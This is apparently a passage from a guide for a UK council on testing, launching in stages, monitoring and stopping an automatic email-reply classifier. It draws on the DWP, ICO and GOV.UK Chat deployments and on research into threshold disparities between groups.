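Sending uncertain messages to staff usually reduces errors overall, but the benefit may go to people whom the classifier already handles well. Suppose that 60 of the council's 600 sensitive messages come from people writing in a second language, and that the 12 misses at the lowest threshold include four of theirs. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents the eight misses among everybody else and none of these four:

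| | Miss rate at a threshold of 50% | Miss rate at a threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 540 messages from other writers | 1.5% | 0% |
| 60 messages in a second language | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| All 600 | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The overall miss rate falls by two-thirds, yet the gap between the groups grows. This can happen when the classifier is confidently wrong about one group's messages, so a threshold does not catch the errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) called the problem "insidious" because average accuracy improves and the system appears to be working. It also found that letting a model decline cases can still work well if the model is equally accurate for every group beforehand.

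A threshold that meets its target overall can still miss it for one language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) studied a simple classifier that sorted news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa. The software listed every plausible label for each article. If the list had only one label, the software applied it; otherwise, it passed the article to a person. The target was for the list to include the right label at least 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, it did so in 90.2% of cases overall but only 77.5% for Somali. Of the Somali articles that the software labelled on its own, 79.5% had the right label.

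A separate threshold for Somali raised that figure to 94.4%, but the share of Somali articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. The share for Nigerian Pidgin was under 8%. A council that followed this approach would need enough staff for the languages its software handles worst, and people who write in those languages would wait longer for routine answers.

The software did worst on languages missing from its training data. In a second task, it judged whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. The shared threshold let it label 9.3% of tweets in Oromo and 16.8% in Tigrinya. Only 33.8% and 37.6% of those labels were correct, little better than picking one of the three at random. A council should therefore send staff any message in a language it has not tested.

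Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough. That holds for their target of at most 10% of messages getting a wrong automatic label, but not for a limit of 1%. If 5% of the council's messages about vulnerable people were in a second language, it would receive four such messages a month and need more than six years to collect 299. The study is a workshop preprint and used a deliberately cheap model. A better model would send fewer messages to people, but the researchers expect the gap between the two kinds of threshold to remain because it comes from how the threshold is set, not from the model.

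They also found that the guarantee can fail when the sample changes. When they set the thresholds on one published set of tweets and tested them on another from the same collection, the success rate for Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%, even though that dialect had its own threshold.

In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) propose software that declines uncertain predictions and also confident ones that look unfair. It searches for groups that get worse results, compares each person with similar people outside the group, and shows the reviewer why it declined. The software needs to know who belongs to which group, but a council usually has only an email. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that most methods check only broad groups and that declining cases by confidence disproportionately affects small ones.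 A council might find no gap for disabled people in general but miss a large one for people with aphasia.

A threshold that treats groups unequally may also be unlawful. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral rule about uncertainty can have discriminatory effects under the Equality Act 2010, because some groups get uncertain predictions more often and so face a slower or less consistent process. They consider it legally safer to show staff the uncertain prediction with a warning than to withhold it. Their examples are hypothetical decisions about credit and reoffending in which a person always decides, so the argument applies only by analogy to an inbox where staff never read some people's messages. Showing the prediction also makes staff more likely to simply accept it, and the researchers say it is uncertain whether their preferred approach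 leads to better decisions.

The mix of messages that reaches staff can affect their judgement too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods for passing difficult cases to people. On chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up about 3% of the training images, the methods passed on 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of those with the rarer diagnosis. This is partly helpful for a council, since its rare categories are the ones staff should see.

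The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. People whose images were mostly of one type made more mistakes on that type than people with a more balanced set. They may have expected a mixture and begun to doubt a long run of identical answers. Sorting galaxies is very different from handling council emails, and the study concerned rare categories, not groups of people. But it gives the council a reason to check what staff do with flagged messages, since one that an officer clears by mistake is no safer than one the system missed.

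### The Universal Credit flag

The DWP's tool for finding urgent messages in Universal Credit journals shows how these measures look in a large live service. It screens about two million messages a month, with a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% in 2024. The department does not publish how many messages are urgent, so the table assumes 1%, or 20,000 a month:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
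|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 15,940 | 4,060 | 20,000 |
| Not urgent | about 88,240 | about 1,891,760 | 1,980,000 |
| Total | about 104,180 | about 1,895,820 | 2,000,000 |

About 4,060 urgent messages a month would go unflagged, but they would make up only 0.2% of unflagged messages because urgent messages are so rare. If 0.5% of messages were urgent, about 2,030 urgent messages a month would go unflagged.

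Staff still read every message, flagged or not. DWP says the tool replaced a process of flagging messages by hand that took more than 24 hours. The tool is therefore probably an improvement for most urgent messages.

The true recall may be well below 79.7%, because the staff whose labels were used for training had flagged only messages with particular key words. Suppose 16,000 of the 20,000 urgent messages contain a key word, and the tool catches 79.7% of them, or 12,752. Suppose it catches only 10% of the other 4,000, or 400, because similar messages were labelled non-urgent in the training data. It would then catch 13,152 of the 20,000, a true recall of 66%, but a test against the key-word labels would still give 79.7%.

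Testing on more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The department had 53,635 messages labelled urgent and kept 20% of its data for testing, so the test set had about 10,700 urgent messages. If the published recall came from that test, its confidence interval would be less than one percentage point either way, but the recall could still be 14 points too high.

To find the true figure, somebody would have to judge a random sample of unflagged messages without relying on key words. If 0.2% of them are urgent, 1,000 messages would contain about two and 10,000 about 20. The department's case managers read these messages anyway and can flag any urgent ones that the tool missed. Counting those flags would give only a minimum number of misses, since a busy case manager may deal with an urgent message without flagging it.

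### A pass mark for the council inbox

The table gives an example pass mark for the council. The first three rows cover routing as a whole, so a message counts as a miss if the sender gets an automatic reply. The fourth covers flags, because an unflagged message may wait too long even if staff read it. The evidence column assumes a random sample and 95% confidence.

| What the council measures | Limit | Evidence needed | Misses a year at the limit | Who should set the limit |
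|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from or about vulnerable people answered automatically | Below 0.5% | None in 598 | About 5 | Councillors, advised by safeguarding leads |
| Legal queries answered automatically | Below 1% | At most 1 in 473 | About 14 | Councillors, advised by the council's chief lawyer |
| Complaints answered automatically | Below 2% | At most 2 in 313 | About 96 | Councillors, advised by the complaints manager |
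| Messages from or about vulnerable people without a flag | Below 5% | At most 20 in 598 | About 48 | Safeguarding leads |
| Misses in each language or group that labellers can identify | The same limits as for everybody | A separate test, or no automatic replies for that group | Included above | Councillors, after consulting the people affected |
| Staff time spent on false alarms | 100 hours a month | Count from a random sample of all messages | Not applicable | Managers who must provide the staff |

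Every figure in the "limit" column is a value judgement, and so is the choice of 95% confidence. No experiment can determine whether it is acceptable for five vulnerable people a year to receive a standard reply. Statisticians can work out how many messages the council must test only after somebody has chosen the limit.

Councillors should make the most important of these choices because they answer to residents for the result. The supplier gains from a lenient limit and the project team will want to launch, so neither should decide. Councillors may find numbers of people easier to judge than percentages, for example "up to 14 people a year may miss a legal deadline because of this" rather than "a miss rate of 1%". They should also hear from organisations that represent people the errors could affect, such as tenants' groups and domestic abuse charities.

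The limits for the three categories need no correction for multiple tests, because the system has to pass all of them. A system that is unsafe for vulnerable people has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that category, however well it does on complaints.

Coverage, the share of messages answered automatically, has no pass mark, because a target such as 40% would put the team under pressure to lower the threshold to reach it. Coverage should be whatever share the system can answer while meeting the other limits. If that share is very small, the council may decide that automatic replies are not worth the cost.

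Some misses do little harm, such as when the system gives a widower the right bin day but should have sent his message to staff. The council could let labellers mark messages that a standard reply would answer safely, and leave those out of the count of misses. The labellers would have to do this before seeing how the system handled each message, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide that every miss was harmless.

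The routing in the example fails. Even at a threshold of 97%, it answers three of the 80 messages from or about vulnerable people (nearly 4%), and raising the threshold further would mostly remove correct replies. The council should check what the three messages were about. If all three reported missed bins, the council could take missed bins off the allow-list, let the system answer only questions about collection dates, and test the new routing on 598 messages that nobody on the team has seen.

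## Switching on automatic replies in stages and checking them afterwards

Suppose the council cuts its allow-list to questions about collection dates, as its failed test suggested, and the new routing then passes a test on stored messages. That test cannot show whether the live system drops attachments or sends a template that went out of date last week. If the council switches on the replies in stages rather than all in one morning, it can find such faults while staff still read everything, or while few residents are affected.

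### The four stages

In the first stage, silent running, the system classifies live messages and records any reply it would have sent, but sends nothing. Staff work through the inbox as usual without seeing the labels. Any sensitive message the system would have answered must be among those with a recorded reply, so the council can read all of those instead of sampling the whole inbox. Reading 2,000 such messages a month at a minute each would take about 33 hours.

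Silent running can also supply the 598 fresh messages from or about vulnerable people that the pass mark requires. Collecting them takes seven and a half months, during which the council's readers spend 250 hours checking 15,000 unsent replies, at a cost of about £6,000. The readers can overlook a sensitive message too, so a second person should recheck a share of the replies.

The second stage, drafts for staff, can start after about two months, because an officer still sees each message before a reply goes out. The count towards 598 continues during this stage. The readers should not be the officers who handle the drafts, since people who have seen a suggested label tend to agree with it.

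A low rejection rate in this stage may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. The council can find out which by planting deliberately wrong drafts and having a supervisor stop any that officers approve before they reach residents. Suppose officers reject 14 of 2,000 real drafts and catch 35 of 50 planted ones. They are catching about 70% of errors, so probably 20 of the real drafts were wrong and six of those went to residents.

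| Stage | Evidence that opens it | Who signs it off | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A completed data protection assessment and a first test on stored messages | Service manager and data protection officer | Messages arrive late or go missing |
| Drafts for staff | Two months of silent running with no unexplained misses | Head of the service and safeguarding lead | Officers miss more than one in ten planted errors |
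| Autonomous replies about collection dates | The full pass mark, and a rehearsal of switching the system off | Councillors, with written agreement from the safeguarding lead and chief lawyer | Any of the stopping rules the council has set |
| One more category at a time | Three months of live replies within the limits, and a separate test of the new category | The same people | The new category goes back to drafts |

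With officers catching only 70% of planted errors, the council in this example would go back to silent running and find out why.

In the first month of automatic replies, staff should read each one on the day it goes out, so that a resident who got a wrong answer hears from a person within a day. This takes the same 33 hours as before.

Each new category needs its own test because it brings different senders, but all the categories share one limit. The council's pass mark allows the system to answer fewer than 0.5% of messages from or about vulnerable people, or about five a year. If each of five categories had its own allowance of that size, the total could reach 24 people a year without any single test failing.

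The people who sign should be able to refuse, and they need time to do so. The supplier should provide evidence but should not sign.

### The Information Commissioner's registration inbox

The ICO has run a narrow version of the third stage since 19 May 2021. Organisations and sole traders that handle personal data must usually pay it a fee, and they write to its registration inbox about payments and changes of details. The inbox receives about 23,000 emails a month. Before the launch, staff read and answered them by hand and had a backlog of about 4,000.

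The software looks for one kind of request, a change of business address. If it detects one with at least 80% confidence, it sends a link to an online form. Every other email gets an acknowledgement with an expected response time. The software cannot change an address itself, and the sender needs a security PIN to change it.

ICO's *Machine Learning* (2021), the project's data protection impact assessment, reports that the ICO assessed a proof of concept before approving the project, and that no automatic emails went to customers while the supplier, ICS.AI, trained the model. Once the service was live, every email would still arrive in the inbox unaltered for staff to process. The partly redacted published version gives no error rate. The director responsible signed the assessment on the day the tool went live, which left little time to act on any late objection.

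A threshold of 80% would be far too low for the council's sensitive cases, and the true certainty may be lower still. The tool is a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence:

odds of an address change = starting odds × ratio for first word × ratio for second word × …

Each word's ratio is how many times as common it is in emails about a change of address as in other emails. In an invented example, one email in five is about a change of address, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. The words "moved" and "premises" are each four times as common in those emails as in others. An email with both words has odds of 1/4 × 4 × 4, or 4 to 1, which is a chance of 80%, so the sender gets the link. But if the two words nearly always appear together, the second adds almost no information, and the real chance is about 50%.

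The ICO could tolerate this because a wrong label does little harm. ICS.AI's *Information Commissioner's Office use AI and automation to handle large query volumes* reports that the tool handles around 5,000 emails a month. If half the links were wrong, about 2,500 senders a month would get a form they did not need, but they would keep their place in the queue. The low threshold is safe because the ICO sends a reply without closing the case. In the council's example, an automatic reply closes the case.

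Also, most senders are businesses asking about a fee, so few messages should come from people in danger, although a sender could write about something else.

As a further safeguard, the ICO contacts people who receive the link but neither respond nor complete the form, according to Government Transformation Magazine's *The algorithmic tool freeing ICO's resources*, which draws on an interview with the ICO's digital director, Mike Fitzgerald. Robodebt, by contrast, treated people's silence as evidence against them.

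ICS.AI's claim of a 95% success rate is weak evidence of how well the tool works on the inbox. The supplier does not define success, and the page that makes the claim also gives the accuracy of a separate ICO chatbot as 97% in one place and over 85% in another. Only the lower figure appears in ICO's *Chatbot*, the regulator's own record of that service.

The tool probably still runs. The ICO (2023) confirmed in a freedom of information response that the tool was in use that November. In its privacy notice, as it stood in November 2025, the ICO told people that machine learning tools review their emails, that they may get an automatic reply, and that staff will process the original. The notice does not name the registration inbox, but the description fits this tool better than the ICO's newer language model, which opens cases from emailed complaints and queries but sends no replies. ICS.AI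 still describes the tool in the present tense on a page that mentions events of January 2026.

The ICO's newer system handles riskier mail from complaint mailboxes, which receive all kinds of sensitive information, and it only fills in the case record. According to the ICO, an officer must review each case the system creates and give feedback on whether the automation worked. This resembles the council's second stage, and the ICO could use the feedback to measure the error rate on its own emails.

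### GOV.UK Chat's staged launch

GOV.UK Chat answers a much wider range of questions, on everything from tax to visas. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's main website, built it to answer from the published guidance. It writes a new answer each time, so a correctly labelled question can still get a wrong reply.

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023 and widened access gradually. In a pilot on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. A second pilot gave 641 people access through the GOV.UK app for four weeks, and they asked 2,670 questions. On 26 March 2026 GDS made the tool available to all users of the app without announcing it. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, and the tool was performing as well as in the recent pilot.

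A quiet launch is a useful stage for a council to copy. It limits how many people an early fault affects, and its users are ordinary people with real questions, whereas pilot volunteers may be more patient or more confident with technology.

The software first searches each question for personal data, such as a phone number or email address, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model, called the router, then sorts the remaining questions by what the person wants. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions as examples. The router picks a response from a fixed set, so a greeting does not trigger a search and a request for advice gets a suggestion of where to go next. For a genuine question, the software finds relevant passages of guidance, and a language model writes an answer from them. Separate guardrails block inappropriate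 questions beforehand and check the answer afterwards.

The personal data check suits a service that only explains public guidance, but it could do harm in a council's chat window. If someone wrote "He's outside again, please ring me on this number", the software would reject the message because of the phone number. A council that adopted this check would have to run its detector for people at risk before checking for personal data.

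The router does the same job as the council's classifier, so its errors matter in the same way. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the tool's transparency record from October 2025, describes tests of precision and recall on questions that people had labelled with the correct route, but gives no figures for either. The tool also cannot pass anyone to a department's staff, although some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. GDS is working on this for the longer term.

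According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Many of the answers marked wrong addressed only part of the question. The tool answers 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because it asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

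If the 90% applies only to questions that got an answer, then out of 100 questions within scope, 79 receive an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. People who receive no answer can look elsewhere, but those who receive an inaccurate one may not realise that they need to.

### What an average across topics hides

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns on tax for people with little money, tried common tax questions on the tool in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers. One was a correct and thorough answer about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest has to file a tax return.

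When LITRG asked whether somebody who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, the tool wrongly answered that no tax would arise. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in value.

The third answer was misleading. LITRG asked whether somebody with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment, and the tool's answer began with a firm no. But the charge applies when total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so somebody with that pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to repay it. The tool then suggested checking total income, but people who read only the first line would miss this.

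LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS did, but it does not give a percentage or the number of questions, and it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Its testers may also have picked topics they knew to be difficult. The test therefore does not refute GDS's 90% figure, but it shows that the tool can confidently give a wrong answer about a large sum of money.

Both results could easily be right. Here is an invented set of 1,000 questions with an average accuracy of 90%:

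| Topic | Questions | Accurate answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 500 | 485 | 97% |
| Childcare | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Tax | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| All topics | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Somebody with a tax question has a one in three chance of a wrong answer, but overall accuracy doesn't show this because most people ask about something else. Overall accuracy also depends on the time of year. If tax questions doubled to 400 in January, when many returns are due, and questions on other topics fell in proportion, it would drop to 84% without any change in the software.

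An average also counts a wrong answer about a driving licence photo the same as one about tax on a house. Accuracy measures only whether the answer fits the question. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give could get an accurate automatic reply the night before an eviction, but in an inbox like the council's, that would count as a miss because the message should have gone to staff.

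GDS could settle part of the disagreement by publishing the results for each topic, with the number of questions each result is based on. A council should ask its supplier for the same figures, and switch on automatic replies only for topics that pass individually.

### What governments require before launch

Few official rules would force the council to do any of this testing. The main UK requirement for individual tools is that central departments publish transparency records. It applies to any tool that deals directly with the public or strongly influences decisions about them, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) tells departments to publish when they pilot or deploy the tool. The guidance gives a council's website chatbot as an example of a tool in scope, though publishing is voluntary for councils. Writing the record usually takes three to five hours once a team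 has the information.

A record can be complete without containing a relevant test. The performance section of the ICO's record for its case-creation tool lists the developer's general benchmarks, including a score of 46% on an advanced mathematics test, but none of them measures how often the model misreads a complaint to the ICO.

The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, advises teams to test a tool fully before deployment and check it regularly afterwards if nobody can review each output, as with a chatbot. The playbook is guidance and sets no pass mark. The ICO also plans guidance on buying AI tools, which will cover public bodies, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

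The ICO's *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) is the most useful British text for the council, although it binds only the ICO. Under the policy, no AI tool may go live until it has passed a documented test against specified safety and performance requirements. A person must review every output unless the responsible board agrees otherwise, so letting a tool reply on its own needs a decision by somebody with the authority to refuse. A later version keeps both rules. The policy does not set the performance requirements, so each project has to define its own.

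In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, assess their impact, monitor them and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must test it another way, for example by sending it queries and checking the outputs. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using non-compliant systems, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances.

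An automatic reply about bin collection days would not count as high-impact, but a system that turned away requests for housing might. One inbox can receive both kinds of message, so an agency that classified the whole system by its intended purpose could leave out requests the system was never meant to answer.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a pass mark. Providers of high-risk systems must test them before release, against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance. High-risk uses include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, and sorting emergency calls. However, the Act's introductory text treats sorting incoming documents into categories as a narrow procedural task, which can exempt a system even if it is used in a high-risk area. The testing duties will therefore often not apply to an ordinary inbox classifier.

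Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties do not bind an English council. Its supplier may have to meet them for customers in the EU, though, and the council could ask to see the results.

### Sampling the replies after they have gone out

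By the end of its second year, the council has added several categories and sends 12,000 automatic replies a quarter. Each quarter, staff draw 600 of these at random and read the original messages, with their attachments and earlier contacts, before looking at the labels. None of the 600 messages proves to be sensitive.

Staff found no sensitive cases in the sample of 600, but up to about 0.5% of the 12,000 replies, or 60, could still have gone to sensitive cases. If staff had found one in the sample, the upper limit would be about 95.

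The council's limits allow about 115 sensitive messages a year, or 29 a quarter, to get an automatic reply. This clean sample is too small to show that the system is within those limits. Showing that would take about 1,200 replies, none of them to a sensitive message. The limit for vulnerable people is much harder to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than five of a year's 48,000 replies went to vulnerable people, staff would have to read about 21,600 of those replies (45%) and find none that did.

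Random sampling is still necessary, because it is the only check that covers people who never contact the council again. But sampling works best for detecting a large failure, so the council also needs other ways to find the rare cases.

### Looking where the misses are likely to be

The most promising automatic replies to check are those sent to people who then contact the council again. Staff should read every reply that was followed within 30 days by another email, a call, a visit or a complaint from the same person or household. The search has to cover all channels, because someone who emailed first may phone the second time.

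Suppose 900 of the quarter's 12,000 replies meet this test. Staff take 15 hours to read them and find 12 sensitive cases. A random sample of 600 from the other 11,100 contains none, so up to about 55 could remain. At least 12 people therefore got the wrong treatment, and the total could be as high as about 67. The council should not apply the rate among the 900 to the other replies, since people with an unsolved problem are more likely to write again.

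The council can also look for missed warnings whenever it opens a safeguarding case, an appeal or a legal claim. The system should search for any automatic reply sent to the same household in the previous six months, and staff should read any exchange it finds and decide whether it contained a warning that the classifier missed. Some people will neither contact the council again nor appear in other records, so a member of staff could phone 50 randomly chosen recipients each quarter and ask whether the reply settled the matter.

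None of these checks would catch a sudden failure quickly. The ICO reviews its inbox tool monthly, which is reasonable when staff process every email. At the council, a detector that failed the day after a monthly review could affect nearly 4,000 replies before the next one. GDS monitors GOV.UK Chat continuously and uses software to flag possible problems for a person to review.

A simple check is to send 20 invented messages through the live system each morning before it may reply to anybody. They should include an obvious complaint, a threat of legal action and a message from someone in danger, and all 20 should reach staff. If any don't, something has broken, but a pass is only weak evidence of good recall because the messages are easy and always the same.

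The council should also watch the number of flags. If the system normally flags about 77 messages each working day but flags only 40 on a Tuesday, the cause is probably a fault rather than a real drop in sensitive messages. A detector may have stopped working, or a new web form may be removing text the detector needs.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. The ICO's policy treats a material change to a tool, such as to its scope, users or data, as a new use that needs approval again. The council should apply the same rule to changes in its model, prompts, thresholds, allow-list, templates and web forms.

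Replacing the model is the most obvious reason to test again. GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it could adopt newer models, and its transparency record lists the exact version in use. The council's contract should also specify the version and forbid the supplier from changing it without notice. When a replacement arrives, the council can run it alongside the old model without letting it send replies. Even if each model misses two messages out of 598, they may miss messages from different people, so staff should read every message on which the models disagree.

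General benchmarks cannot replace this test. When the ICO changed the model in its case-creation tool, it updated the public record in April 2026 with the new model's benchmark results. Higher general-knowledge scores would not show whether the model extracts the right details from complaints. The ICO could check this by comparing officers' feedback on each case from the weeks before and after the change.

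Each retest needs messages the team has not yet studied. The council can take these from the random sample it sets aside every month.

Changes in policy are easier to miss because nobody changes the software. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations began when Parliament changed one word in the law and the agencies left their system as it was. To prevent this, each template should have a named owner in the service it concerns and an expiry date no more than six months ahead. If the owner does not renew the template, it stops working and the messages go to staff. For example, when the council moves collections from Tuesday to Thursday, the officer who changes the timetable should have to approve the new reply before the system can send it.

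### Rules for stopping

The ICO's policy requires a way to pause or stop every AI tool and to tell those affected in good time. The council should rehearse stopping automatic replies before launch, including what happens to messages already in progress. Any duty manager should be able to stop the replies at any hour without permission. Restarting them should require approval from the people who signed off the launch.

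All automatic replies should stop immediately if the morning check fails, the model is changed without approval, or a reply may have contributed to a serious injury. If a template is wrong, only the replies in its category need to stop.

Each miss should lead to a review within a day, and to a pause in automatic replies for that category if the same reply could hurt somebody else. The pass mark allows about five misses a year among vulnerable people, so stopping the whole system for every miss would switch it off several times a year even while it met its limits.

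The council also needs to set a number of misses at which it stops the system, whatever the explanation. The limit of five misses a year is 1.25 a quarter, and the checks might find half of them. If the system were exactly at its limit, staff would find two or more in a quarter about one time in eight. Stopping at two would therefore cause an occasional unnecessary pause, but the extra staff time is better than leaving vulnerable people with the wrong answer while the council waits for stronger proof.

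A pause still adds considerable work for staff. If they take six minutes over each message, 4,000 messages a month will take 400 hours. A council that has cut its team because of the automatic replies may feel unable to switch them off, so it should keep a plan for borrowing staff from other services. During a pause, the system can still acknowledge messages and give emergency numbers.

### Telling people and reopening their cases

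Suppose a supplier's update on 1 June breaks the complaints detector, and the council notices on 15 June. By then the system has sent 2,000 automatic replies. Staff stop the system, then run the 2,000 messages it answered through the last version that passed its test. That version flags 110, which staff read the same day. They read the other 1,890 over the following week, because the earlier version can miss complaints too.

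The council can trace the people affected by a fault only if it has kept, for every automatic reply, the original message, the text sent, the result of each check, and the versions of the model and template. The ICO keeps emails in its registration inbox for 12 months, and GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for the same period. A council that deleted messages after 60 days could not trace the people affected by a fault it found in the third month.

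Each person whose case the system missed should hear from a named member of staff who has already read the message. The staff member should apologise, explain that software sent the earlier reply, and describe what the council is doing now. If the message mentioned abuse, staff must first find a safe way to make contact. If a reply disclosed personal information, such as a new address sent to a former partner, the council normally has 72 hours from discovering the breach to report it to the ICO.

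The reopened case keeps its original date. A complaint that arrived on 2 June is already late on 15 June, and the council should record it as late. If someone missed a deadline because of the reply, the council should accept a late request if the law allows. If a tribunal controls the deadline, the council can write a letter confirming that its mistake caused the delay.

People should not have to prove what the council's records already show. Australia's Ombudsman made a similar point after the benefit cancellations. The council should calculate any loss it can, such as a late fee or a missed discount, and compensate the resident without waiting for a claim. It should ask about other losses, because a resident may have taken a day off work or borrowed money while the case was filed among the closed enquiries.
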